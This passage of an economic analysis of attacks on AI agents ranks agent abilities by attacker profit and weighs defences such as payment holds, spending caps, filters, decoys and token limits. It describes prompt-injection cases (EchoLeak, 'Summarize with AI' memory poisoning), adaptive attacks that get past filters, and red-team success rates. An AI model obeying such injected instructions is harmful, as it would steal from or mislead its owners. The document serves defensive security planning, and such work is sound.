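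| Trading | Every agent that reads a news feed (I) | 62% (M) | $5–20 per order in a thinly traded stock (I) | Takes capital and a brokerage account (I) | Broker has a record (I) | 7 |
| Long-term memory | Everyone who clicks a link (I) | Unknown (U) | Depends on the agent's other abilities (U) | Only through another ability (I) | Same as for that ability (I) | None of its own |

Only seven of the 40 entries are marked M, and six of those are success rates from laboratory tests. The tests used different models and methods, so we can't conclude from them, for example, that trading agents are easier to fool than coding agents. The value per agent is unknown for seven of the eight abilities. Companies that run agents could fill in much of that column, since they know their customers' spending limits and which keys their agents hold.

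The third to sixth places could easily change. Wallets are attractive targets for thieves, but too few agents may have them to support a large criminal business. If wallets became as common as email access, they could move to first place. Email access is more common, but attacks through it are harder to profit from. *Agentic AI Security* reports that EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, could have let an attacker extract data by sending an email, without any action by the user. The attacker would still have had to find a buyer for the data.

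Reach matters most when the attacker's costs don't grow with the number of victims. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model of many agents that share one AI model. In it, a larger group of agents is a more attractive target if the prize grows with the number of agents and the cost of the attack does not. Influencing recommendations roughly fits this description, but stealing payments doesn't, because twice as many thefts require about twice as many money mules.

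### Manipulation before theft

Businesses have begun to manipulate AI assistants for profit. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the business as a trusted source. Microsoft checked links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor. Free software adds the button to a website, so the fixed cost of the attack is close to zero.

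Microsoft reports that every case involved a real company and none involved criminals. This is partly because it was counting promotional prompts. It doesn't report how often the prompts changed a recommendation. Microsoft sells both an AI assistant and security software, and it says several techniques no longer worked on its assistant.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that injections meant to influence reputations outnumbered those meant to steal data by 117 to 1. The ratio falls to 14 to 1 if each website counts once, because some sites repeat the same text on hundreds of pages. Most of the reputation injections promoted a product or other content, but 502 asked for positive reviews and 48 promoted a job candidate, who would profit through a salary if hired.

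A thief can earn more per agent than a shop but less overall if the thief's page is shut down sooner. Suppose 10,000 agents a day read a page with hidden text. With the baseline values, a thief robs 100 owners in a day and keeps $6,000, but needs at least 50 mules if each can handle two transfers. Now suppose a shop's hidden text changes 4% of the agents' answers, one in ten of the affected users buys something, and the shop makes $15 on each sale. The shop earns $600 a day and needs no mules. If complaints shut down the thief's page after one day, the shop matches the thief's total earnings after ten days.

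The shop also risks much less. Its owner could lose customers if the trick became public, but is unlikely to go to prison. But the extra profit may not last, because rivals can install the same free software and cancel out one another's efforts.

Criminals can reuse the techniques these businesses develop. A fraudulent shop could add the same button to its website, and its victims would make the payments themselves. One of the prompts that Microsoft found promoted a site whose name was easy to confuse with a well-known site's. Long-term memory makes such tricks more valuable because one click can influence recommendations for months.

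### Why developer credentials may attract more investment than payments

An agent that can pay bills may be a less attractive target for thieves than it looks, because whoever promises to refund stolen money has a strong reason to keep payments reversible. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain this incentive in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* US rules limit a consumer's loss to $50 when a thief empties her bank account. If customers could make untraceable, irreversible payments, a dishonest customer could send money to herself, report a theft and collect a refund.

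The same argument should apply to agents. A card company that refunds owners of hijacked agents has to be able to recover the money, or owners could claim refunds for hijackings that never happened. So payments by consumers' agents will probably stay reversible, or require the owner's confirmation, as long as someone other than the owner covers the losses.

The $50 protection doesn't cover businesses such as the design firm, but banks often recover stolen money for them too. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from organizations, totaling about $5 million, and banks blocked or reversed 79% of that amount.

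The thieves didn't necessarily lose all of that 79%. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a hacked account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has lost $8,100, which the thief still has. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief has really robbed the mule. They cite an estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule.

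Splitting a theft into small payments may not hide it. Florêncio and Herley calculate that someone who takes $10,000 in $10 payments has an even chance of escaping notice only if the victim notices fewer than 0.07% of them. The same calculation applies to 1,000 agents that each pay $10 into one account, if a single complaint is enough to freeze that account. A bank may wait for several complaints, which would give the thief better odds.

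This evidence is old and mostly concerns US bank accounts. It also suggests that stolen bank passwords are worth little, since sellers offered them for at most about 5% of the balance. Developer credentials are different because a thief can use a cloud key to run programs or copy private code, and no bank can reverse either. The key may also give access to more keys, as it did after the attack on Nx.

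*SoK* separates attackers' goals into "outcomes", such as fraud and data theft, and "enablers", which give an attacker more power to achieve them. Stealing a developer's key is an enabler. An attacker who spends $20,000 on a way to steal keys can switch from reselling computing power to extortion if the resale price falls. One who spends as much on getting agents to pay false bills could lose most of it if banks start holding payments to new recipients for a day.

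Stolen credentials may still earn thieves little, because many keys stop working or give access to nothing valuable. Nobody has published what a typical thief earns from them.

### Other rankings

The best-known lists of AI security risks come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2025) published a list of the top ten risks for agents that drew on more than 100 contributors. A review board with members from bodies such as NIST and the European Commission then evaluated it. The risks include hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools and abusing its privileges, but OWASP's announcement doesn't discuss what an attacker would earn from any of them.

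OWASP also ranks risks for language model applications in general, and in 2026 it compared its experts' votes with incident records for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records and could classify 6,639 of them. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few cases were recorded. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power than it should have, rose to third place. According to a contributor whom OWASP (2026) quotes, the votes and records matched most clearly on this risk.

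The records came from public databases of software flaws and a database of harm caused by AI. A flaw can enter such a database even if no criminal has used it, so the counts partly measure what security researchers choose to look for. The counts can help developers avoid common mistakes, but they are weak evidence of which mistakes are profitable to exploit.

A workshop on crime and AI, whose findings appeared in 2020, did consider profit. Greatrix (2020), in *AI enabled future crime*, reports that experts from universities, companies, the police and security agencies ranked 20 crimes, and that fake audio and video came first. They scored each crime for harm to victims (h), criminal profit (p), how achievable it was (a) and how hard it would be to defeat (d). *AI-enabled future crime* gives the rule for combining the scores:

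level of concern = the smaller of (a + d) and (h + p)

A crime that is easy to commit but does little harm and earns little ranks low, as it should. But a high harm score can offset a low profit score, so a crime with +2 for harm and −2 for profit gets the same total as one that is average on both. This scoring is reasonable for a government that wants to protect the public, but less useful for predicting what thieves will do.

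Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer the most detailed numerical forecast. The team, led by the organization SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack that criminals or states might carry out with AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage. For each one,

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

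The team first estimated these values for a world without useful AI, then asked how they would change as AI models solved harder hacking tasks. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other eight attacks, the team had a language model play five experts.

Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences matter for a ranking because the quantities are multiplied together. In two of the nine scenarios, access to late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the harm, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise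 against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Their formula counts victims' losses instead of attackers' profit. If a company refuses to pay a ransom and spends $100,000 restoring its computers, the formula counts a $100,000 loss even though the attacker earns nothing. Profit can influence the number of attackers, but Murray and colleagues say criminals publish very little about their costs.

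The models also cover attacks by AI, not attacks on agents. They would be hard to adapt because they start from how often an attack has happened, and multiplying a past frequency of zero by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new threats would need a different approach. The five questions avoid this problem by starting from what an attacker could earn, although most of the answers are still uncertain.

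### What could upset the order

States and saboteurs aren't motivated by profit, so they would attack capabilities in a different order. For a spy, email and documents would move from fifth place to first. A saboteur would value code execution for the damage it can do, even on a computer with no credentials. Averaging their rankings with those of thieves would produce a list that describes none of them, so a defender who expects spies needs a second list.

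Criminals may also find ways to make money that nobody has thought of, which are harder to forecast. The table considers each ability separately, but some combinations could be worth much more than the same abilities on their own. For example, an agent that can both receive bank transfers and send cryptocurrency could do the work of a money mule. Criminals might then want to hijack even agents whose owners have no money. If this became common, mules would no longer be scarce, and card and bank payments could move up several places in the table.

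Defences also change which capabilities attackers target first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attackers adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete. Suppose a thief can make a false payment of $120 or steal a key worth $50. If banks reverse 50% of the payment, the thief keeps $60 and the payment is the better target. If banks start to reverse 90%, the thief keeps only $12, and the key, still worth $50, becomes the better target.

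Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort shifts it towards irreversible harm when defenders get better at detecting attacks. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the result is a good reason to expect better fraud detection at banks to push thieves towards wallets and credentials.

A new defence may also look more effective at first than it is. *Agentic AI Security* cites tests of eight defences against indirect prompt injection, in which attackers who adapted their methods to the defence succeeded about half the time. A low success rate for old attacks therefore isn't a good reason to move a capability down the list.

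### Signs that would change the ranking

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which combine data with experts' opinions and let analysts revise their estimates as evidence arrives. A defender can reason the same way about a single question, such as whether criminals have found a profitable way to steal money through agents that make payments.

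Suppose a defender starts with a 20% probability that attackers have found a profitable method of exploiting a particular agent capability. An advert for a tool that uses the method might be 90% likely to appear if the method is profitable and 60% likely if it isn't, since scammers advertise too. Seeing the advert would raise the probability only to 27%. Evidence that buyers are renewing their subscriptions to the tool might be 60% likely if the method is profitable and 15% likely if it isn't, which would raise the probability from 20% to 50%. These figures are invented to illustrate why a defender should look for signs that would be rare if the attack weren't profitable.

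| Sign | Strong evidence | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool prices | Buyers keep renewing at a steady or rising price | Raises the ability that the tool attacks |
| Prices of stolen keys | Prices hold up while the supply grows | Raises credentials and computing capacity |
| Repeat campaigns | The same group returns with a new injection soon after a company blocks the old one | Raises the ability under attack |
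| Specialized sellers | Someone offers to cash out payments from hijacked agents for a share of the money | Raises card and bank payments |
| Disputed purchases | Owners dispute agents' purchases more often than their own | Raises card and bank payments |
| New permissions | Companies remove confirmation steps or let more agents send cryptocurrency | Raises payments or wallets before any theft occurs |

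A falling tool price could mean that the tool doesn't work or that many sellers now know how to make it. If new sellers keep arriving and old ones stay as the price falls, the attack is probably getting cheaper, but if sellers leave, the attack probably doesn't pay.

Several reports of the same campaign should count as one sign. In the example, a second sign as strong as the renewals would raise the probability from 50% to 80% only if it were independent of the first. If two security companies had found the same group of buyers, the probability should stay at 50%.

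## How to divide spending among defences

A defender who knows which abilities attackers will want still has to decide which defences to buy. In the invented baseline, an attacker must reach about 36,400 agents to break even, and defences differ in how much they raise that number.

| Change | Attacker's income per agent, after marginal cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 cents | 36,400 |
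| Halve the cash-out share, to 15% | 25 cents | 80,000 |
| Cap the value within reach at $50 | 10 cents | 200,000 |
| Cut the success rate tenfold, to 0.1% | 1 cent | 2,000,000 |

The success rate, the value within reach and the cash-out share are multiplied together, so dividing any one of them by ten would raise the break-even point to 2,000,000. Cutting the success rate looks best only because the last row uses the largest cut.

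Modest defences therefore work well together. An attacker earns an average of 60 cents per agent reached and spends five cents to reach each one, so cutting those earnings twelvefold makes the attack unprofitable at any scale. A defender can do that by halving the cash-out share, capping the value at $50, and cutting the success rate by a third.

### Cost and adaptation

Suppose a company has 100,000 customers who each own one agent. It can hold payments to new recipients for a day, which halves the cash-out share and costs each owner $1 a year in late payments. It can run a filter that cuts the success rate tenfold, for $2 per owner. Or it can set a $50 cap and require the owner to approve any payment above it. If each owner approves two bills a month, spends a minute on each, and values her time at $30 an hour, the cap costs her $12 a year.

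Attackers can also respond. Suppose they can spend $2,000 to find new wording that gets past the filter often enough to bring the success rate back to 0.5%. New wording doesn't help against a hold or a cap.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Break-even at first | Break-even after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Filter | $200,000 | 2,000,000 | 88,000 |
| Cap | $1.2 million | 200,000 | 200,000 |
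| Hold and filter | $300,000 | Never profitable | 220,000 |

The filter is the best single defence until attackers adapt. After that, it is barely better than the hold and costs twice as much. When attackers can reach 100,000 agents, neither defence is enough to deter the attack alone, but the two together deter it for a quarter of what the cap costs.

The defences a company needs depend on how many agents the attacker can reach. A company with 50,000 customers might need only the hold, but an injection that also works on competitors' products can reach many more agents than the company has customers.

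### Which part of the profit each defence reduces

| Defence | What it reduces or raises | Attackers' likely response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | Lowers the success rate | New wording | Computing costs, false alarms |
| Spending caps and narrow permissions | Lower the value within reach | Repeated small thefts, richer owners | Owners have to approve exceptions |
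| Payment delays and reversals | Lower the cash-out share | Switching to cryptocurrency | Slower payments |
| Short-lived credentials | Lower the resale value of keys | Using a key immediately | Engineering work |
| Keeping untrusted content away from powerful tools | Lowers the success rate and the value | Changing records the agent trusts | The agent can do less |
| Decoys | Raise the attacker's costs | Checks that identify decoys | Setup and monitoring |

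Google combines several of these defences in its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, along with filters and further model training. Google can change the rules through a settings update, which is faster than retraining a model. The speed matters because an attacker may not recover the cost of an injection that works for only three days. Gavish says training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but doesn't say by how much or what any of the defences cost.

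Google also restricts which tools an agent may use in sequence. The design firm could similarly divide its agent into two parts, one that reads email and drafts payments, and another that never sees an email and can pay only suppliers on the owner's list. This would stop a thief from using a false bill to direct money to a stranger, but a thief who had changed a supplier's bank details would still get paid.

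Short-lived credentials make stolen keys worth less to a buyer. In an earlier example, a stolen key sold for $200 and gave its buyer $500 worth of computing a day for four days. If the key expired after an hour, it would provide about $21 worth of computing and sell for about $2. A thief could still use the key within that hour to copy private code or find longer-lasting keys.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders set up to study attackers and waste their resources. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured how much money decoys can cost an AI attacker. They built a network with 8 decoys and 12 computers with real flaws, and gave an attacking agent $1 to $5 to spend on its model.

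Without a way to recognize decoys, the agent wasted an average of 50 cents on each one it entered. A check after the break-in reduced this to 4.2 cents. With $5, an agent that used such checks broke into 3.7 real computers on average, compared with 2.3 for an agent that picked its targets at random.

The check worked so well partly because the decoys blocked a type of outgoing connection that the real computers allowed. Defenders could allow it on the decoys too, but attackers might then use the decoys to attack other people. A separate check before the break-in identified only half the decoys. The test was also small, with three runs at each budget.

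In the baseline, adding one decoy for every real agent would raise the break-even point from 36,400 to 400,000 if each decoy wasted 50 cents of the attacker's money, but only to 39,400 if each wasted 4.2 cents.

An attacker who only sends an email would lose even less, because the email costs five cents whether or not it goes to a decoy. But a decoy agent that receives a false bill learns which account the thief wants paid. If the bank freezes that account, the thief loses a money mule, who is much harder to replace than an email. Researchers identified spammers' banks in much the same way, by placing test orders.

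### Limits on computing

Some attacks make an agent waste computing power that its owner pays for. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives each part of a task a token allowance based on normal use. Software outside the agent's control counts the tokens, and the agent can't get a new allowance by starting again. If an attack interrupts the work, the agent can use a small reserve to finish it.

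The table compares agents with and without these limits on simulated customer-service tasks, with each attack at its strongest.

| Condition | Tokens per task without limits | Tokens per task with limits | Effect of limits on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Useless text added repeatedly | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
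| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

At $10 per million tokens, the very long result raised the cost of a task from $1.79 to $9.13, and the limits brought it down to $2.11. Agents under attack completed 55–64% of tasks with the reserve and 21–31% without it.

The limits protect the owner's money, but a business rival who wants the agent to fail might benefit from them. When the attack repeatedly added useless text, agents with limits completed 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for agents without them.

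The limits cost almost nothing in normal use, so a company can justify running them without a precise estimate of the threat. Setting them up takes more work, because developers have to define the steps of each task in advance and write checks for whether the agent has completed them. This is easier for a support desk agent than for one with open-ended jobs.

### How much to spend in total

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the best-known model for setting a security budget. In it, the defender chooses the spending z that maximizes

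net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × t × L − z

Here t is the probability of an attack and L is the loss if it succeeds. The probability that an attack succeeds is v before any new spending and S(z, v) after spending z. Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar reduces this probability, but by less than the previous one. The defender should stop spending when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

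For two families of curves, they proved that the best budget is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, v × t × L. Suppose a company expects to lose $600,000 a year, and that spending $100,000 would halve the loss and $200,000 would cut it to a third. These figures fit one of their curves, which puts the best budget at about $145,000, or 24% of the expected loss.

The 37% limit doesn't hold for every curve. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, explain that it holds if S is log-convex in z, meaning that each further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the one before, or a smaller one. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed examples in which enough money removes practically all of the risk. In these, the best budget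 can approach 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if one technical condition is relaxed.

Deterring attackers can have this effect. Suppose six attackers a year each reach all 100,000 agents in the earlier example. Each takes $200,000 and banks recover half, so the total loss is $600,000 a year. The hold alone would prevent half of this for $100,000, a net gain of $200,000. Adding the filter makes the attack unprofitable, so the two defences together save $600,000 for $300,000, a net gain of $300,000. The company should buy both, even though they cost 50% of the expected loss.

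The original model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed. Ebel and Mitra add a rational attacker who can keep trying, and find that defenders should generally spend considerably more. In one of their examples, success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. If each attempt works 75% of the time, the attacker does best by making about two attempts. If the defender reduces this rate to 24%, the attacker does best by making almost four, and by their formula the chance of a breach falls only from 93% to 63%. The attacker gives up when the success rate per attempt falls below 9.5%. A defender who stops spending when the rate is just above that threshold may therefore miss most of the benefit.

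Attacks also tend to come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models a defender who can increase spending as attacks arrive. In simulations, this worked better than a fixed plan. A company that runs agents could keep part of its budget in reserve for the weeks after a new attack appears.

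### Can attackers outspend defenders?

Pensar, which sells AI security testing, argues in *You Will Be Outspent on Tokens* (2026) that AI has given attackers an economic advantage, because anyone with money can now run many agents at once. Each attacker needs only one way into a system, so the defender has to protect every part of it.

Its own figures suggest that such attacks are still expensive. In a UK government test, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network with no active defenders in three of ten attempts. Pensar estimates that each attempt cost $3,500–5,000, or about $12,000–17,000 per success.

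A thief with a cash-out share of 30% would need to steal $40,000–57,000 from each network to recover that cost. Most design firms are therefore safe from this attack for now, no matter how many tokens a thief can afford, but this protection will weaken as models become cheaper.

The total that attackers can profitably spend is limited, even when there are many of them. If ten thieves compete for $30,000 that only the first can keep, and each has an equal chance, none should spend more than $3,000, or $30,000 between them. The victim stands to lose at least $30,000, and so has at least as much reason to spend money on defence as all the thieves combined have to spend on the attack. Overconfident thieves may spend more than they should, and the limit doesn't apply to a state that wants secrets.

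Pensar argues that defenders know their own systems, so they can give their agents design documents and earlier test results that help them search fewer dead ends. This is plausible, since failed searches make up most of the cost of finding flaws, but Pensar doesn't measure the saving. Defenders also don't have to compete with attackers on computing, since an attacker can't get past a well-enforced $50 cap by buying more tokens.

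Some defensive uses of AI may not pay for themselves. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) modelled companies that use language models to help staff review security alerts. Most of the modelled set-ups lost money because staff had to check the language models' work and correct mistakes. The profitable ones used accurate language models through an outside provider and had low upfront costs.

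Letting the most accurate models work without human review made much larger investments worthwhile. But alerts can contain text an attacker wrote, so an unsupervised model could become a target for injection. The estimates count savings in staff time but not the value of stopping a theft sooner, which could be larger if the bank can then reverse the payment.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

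Spending more on finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2 on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
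| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside review, so some may not be real.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a VulnCheck analysis with a much lower count of 217 fixes. The counts differ mostly because they use different definitions. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix.

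The estimated time to clear the backlog depends greatly on which count is used. If maintainers continued at the average rate of 629 fixes in seven months, they would need about four years to clear the remaining reports. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed would take more than 40 years. VulnCheck and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers, but by either count, finding flaws is not the bottleneck.

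Human review is one bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find. Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work to people who are often already overloaded. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 such reports and found that 19 didn't describe security flaws and six described minor ones. He hadn't yet decided on the other nine.

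Organizations that control their own software can fix it faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes fixes to Anthropic's internal systems, although an "issue" may be much less serious than a flaw in public software. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. These companies can assign paid staff to the work, while a small open-source project may depend on one volunteer.

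If a project's maintainers can fix ten flaws a month and receive 50 reports, doubling the number of reports won't lead to more fixes. A company whose agent relies on such a project could therefore gain more by paying for repairs than for another scan. Choosing the ten flaws more carefully could also help considerably. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Many are recent, so that number may rise, but fixing flaws in order of attackers' likely interest should prevent more theft than fixing them in order of discovery.

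### Defences that protect or endanger others

A company's defences can push attackers towards other companies. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models this as a "weakest target" game, in which attackers target the least protected participants. If the company in the earlier example spends $300,000 and the six attackers move to a competitor, the first company's customers are safer, but the total loss may be unchanged.

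An advertised spending cap mainly encourages thieves to look for other targets. Hidden defences can avoid this problem. Car thefts fell sharply in some American cities after enough owners installed hidden tracking devices, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had them. Decoy agents could protect other people's agents in the same way.

When a defence also protects other people, its buyer receives only part of the benefit and has a reason to free-ride, letting others pay for it. A bank that closes money mules' accounts protects customers of every bank, and its own customers may be a small share of those who benefit.

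*The Economics of Information Security*, a survey by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, notes that adding people to a system makes it more reliable if security depends on everyone's total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the most careless person. Testing fits the first case, because each additional tester can find more flaws. An agent's tools are closer to the second. If each tool independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, an agent with five tools has about a 5% chance of having at least one flawed tool, and an agent with 20 tools has about an 18% chance.

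Security also suffers when the people who could prevent a loss don't have to pay for it. Anderson and Moore say incentives are becoming as important as technical design. According to the *Economics and Security Resource Page*, the economist Hal Varian blamed badly allocated incentives for problems ranging from bank fraud to attacks that overload websites. The company in the earlier example could spend $300,000 to prevent $600,000 of losses, but if its customers and their banks bear the whole loss, it gains only a better reputation.

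Existing payment rules don't clearly settle who pays when someone hijacks an agent. In the US, Regulation E's $50 limit on a consumer's loss covers only unauthorized transfers, and a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it. The regulation doesn't specify whether an AI agent is such a "person". For credit cards, liability depends on whether whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A bank could argue that an owner who lets an agent pay her bills has given it that authority, even if an attacker chose the bill.

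Business accounts have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, a bank can often make a business bear the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. If the design firm's agent passes the bank's checks and pays a false bill by bank transfer, the owner may bear the loss unless the bank recovers the money or her contract with the agent's maker shifts the loss to the maker.

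Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making certain bank transfers. The sending and receiving companies split the cost, so a bank that holds a mule's account now has a financial reason to close it. The rules were written for deceived people, and it is less clear how they apply when a fraudster deceives only an agent. A similar split could include the company that makes the agent, since it controls the filters and default spending limits.

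### Losses too large for an ordinary budget

Suppose a company's agents have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, for example by shutting down hospitals' computers. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the 37% rule would allow at most $37,000 for prevention. If the company has only $20 million, it would go bankrupt and lose no more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore $2,000 a year, and the rule would allow at most about $740. The hospitals and their patients would bear nearly all the damage.

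Even an insurer or government that counted the whole loss would have trouble using the average loss. Nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-10,000 chance from a few years of data, and a tenfold error in the estimate would change the budget tenfold. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a certain loss of $100,000 is also as bad as a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, but people can recover from the first much more easily.

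Making an attack unprofitable won't deter a saboteur. And if defences against catastrophic harm share a budget with defences against everyday fraud, the fraud defences will tend to get the money, because a manager can show how much a fraud filter saved last month but can't show which disaster a safeguard prevented.

A separate budget could start from a limit on the harm that a company or regulator will accept. A company might decide that no single agent should be able to shut down more than one hospital's computers, then pay for whatever access controls, backups and human approvals are needed to enforce that. It could still choose the cheapest way to meet the limit, but it couldn't move the money to fraud prevention just because there had been no disaster that year.

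## Testing agents against attackers with budgets

A company can attack its own agent, a practice called red teaming, to find out whether its defences make attacks unprofitable. Most such tests report a single attack success rate. A thief deciding whether to attack would also want to know how many attempts they can afford, what each one costs, how much a success brings in, and whether the same attack text will work on the next victim.

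### A 1% success rate over 100 attempts

If attempts are independent, so that one failure says nothing about the next attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that resists 99% of attacks would probably fail at least once against someone who tried 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

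Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose one agent in 100 obeys every injection and the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times to fool the design firm's agent has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

Published results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen.

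| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

Success rises more slowly than the formula predicts because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an extreme example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer tasks, and about 15 of the attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all on the same task. If every task had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have succeeded at least once on about nine of them.

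Attackers who learn from their failures could do better than the formula predicts, but learning doesn't always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacking model that tried to get another model to break its safety rules. Ten attempts with feedback worked no better than ten independent tries at the first step.

These differences matter most to a thief who wants to rob a particular victim. A thief who sends one email to each of many agents can expect the same number of successes whether or not the attempts are independent. But a thief who keeps emailing the same firm needs to know how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, because each failure gives the firm another chance to notice the attack.

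### An opponent that learns only from profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested agents against an opponent that tried to maximize its profit. Software wrote variations of the opponent's instructions, tried them in sample games, kept the four most profitable and repeated the process for five rounds. The opponent received no list of known attacks, and no judge decided whether its messages were malicious.

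GPT-5.2 played four economic games against six target models. In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 points, and each has a private cost of 30. A deal leaves them 40 points of surplus to share, and both get zero if they don't agree. In the auction, each player values the item at 30, and the higher secret bid wins. In the trade, the seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer values the goods at 80. In the public project, the players must together contribute 100 to a project worth 70 to each of them.

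Wang and colleagues had each model play each game 20 times against the original opponent and 20 times against the improved one. For two of the models, the table shows the opponent's average surplus before and after the search.

| Game | Against GPT-5.2 | Against GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.25 → 39.10 | 20.50 → 65.00 |
| Auction | 7.62 → 16.80 | 12.20 → 29.15 |
| Trade | 17.85 → 36.75 | 29.10 → 60.26 |
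| Public project | 16.50 → 31.30 | 14.50 → 70.00 |

GPT-OSS-120B would have done better by refusing to play. It lost 25 points per game in ultimatum bargaining, and in the public project game it paid the full 100 every time for a project worth 70 to it.

GPT-5.2's deals look even worse than the other player's average surplus of 39.10 suggests. The two players' surpluses add up to 40 whenever they agree, but GPT-5.2's average was −13.10, so the two averages add up to only 26. This implies that GPT-5.2 refused about seven of the 20 deals and lost an average of about 20 points on the other 13.

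The paper labels its 95% confidence intervals as ranges for the opponent's gain, but they seem to describe the opponent's final surplus. For GPT-5.2 in ultimatum bargaining, the printed interval is 25.28 to 52.92, which is centred on 39.10 and excludes the gain of 18.85. Centring the interval on the gain would give a range of about 5 to 33, and uncertainty about the original opponent's surplus would widen it. The intervals for the other three games have the same problem. The opponent still gained in every case, but the size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the tables.

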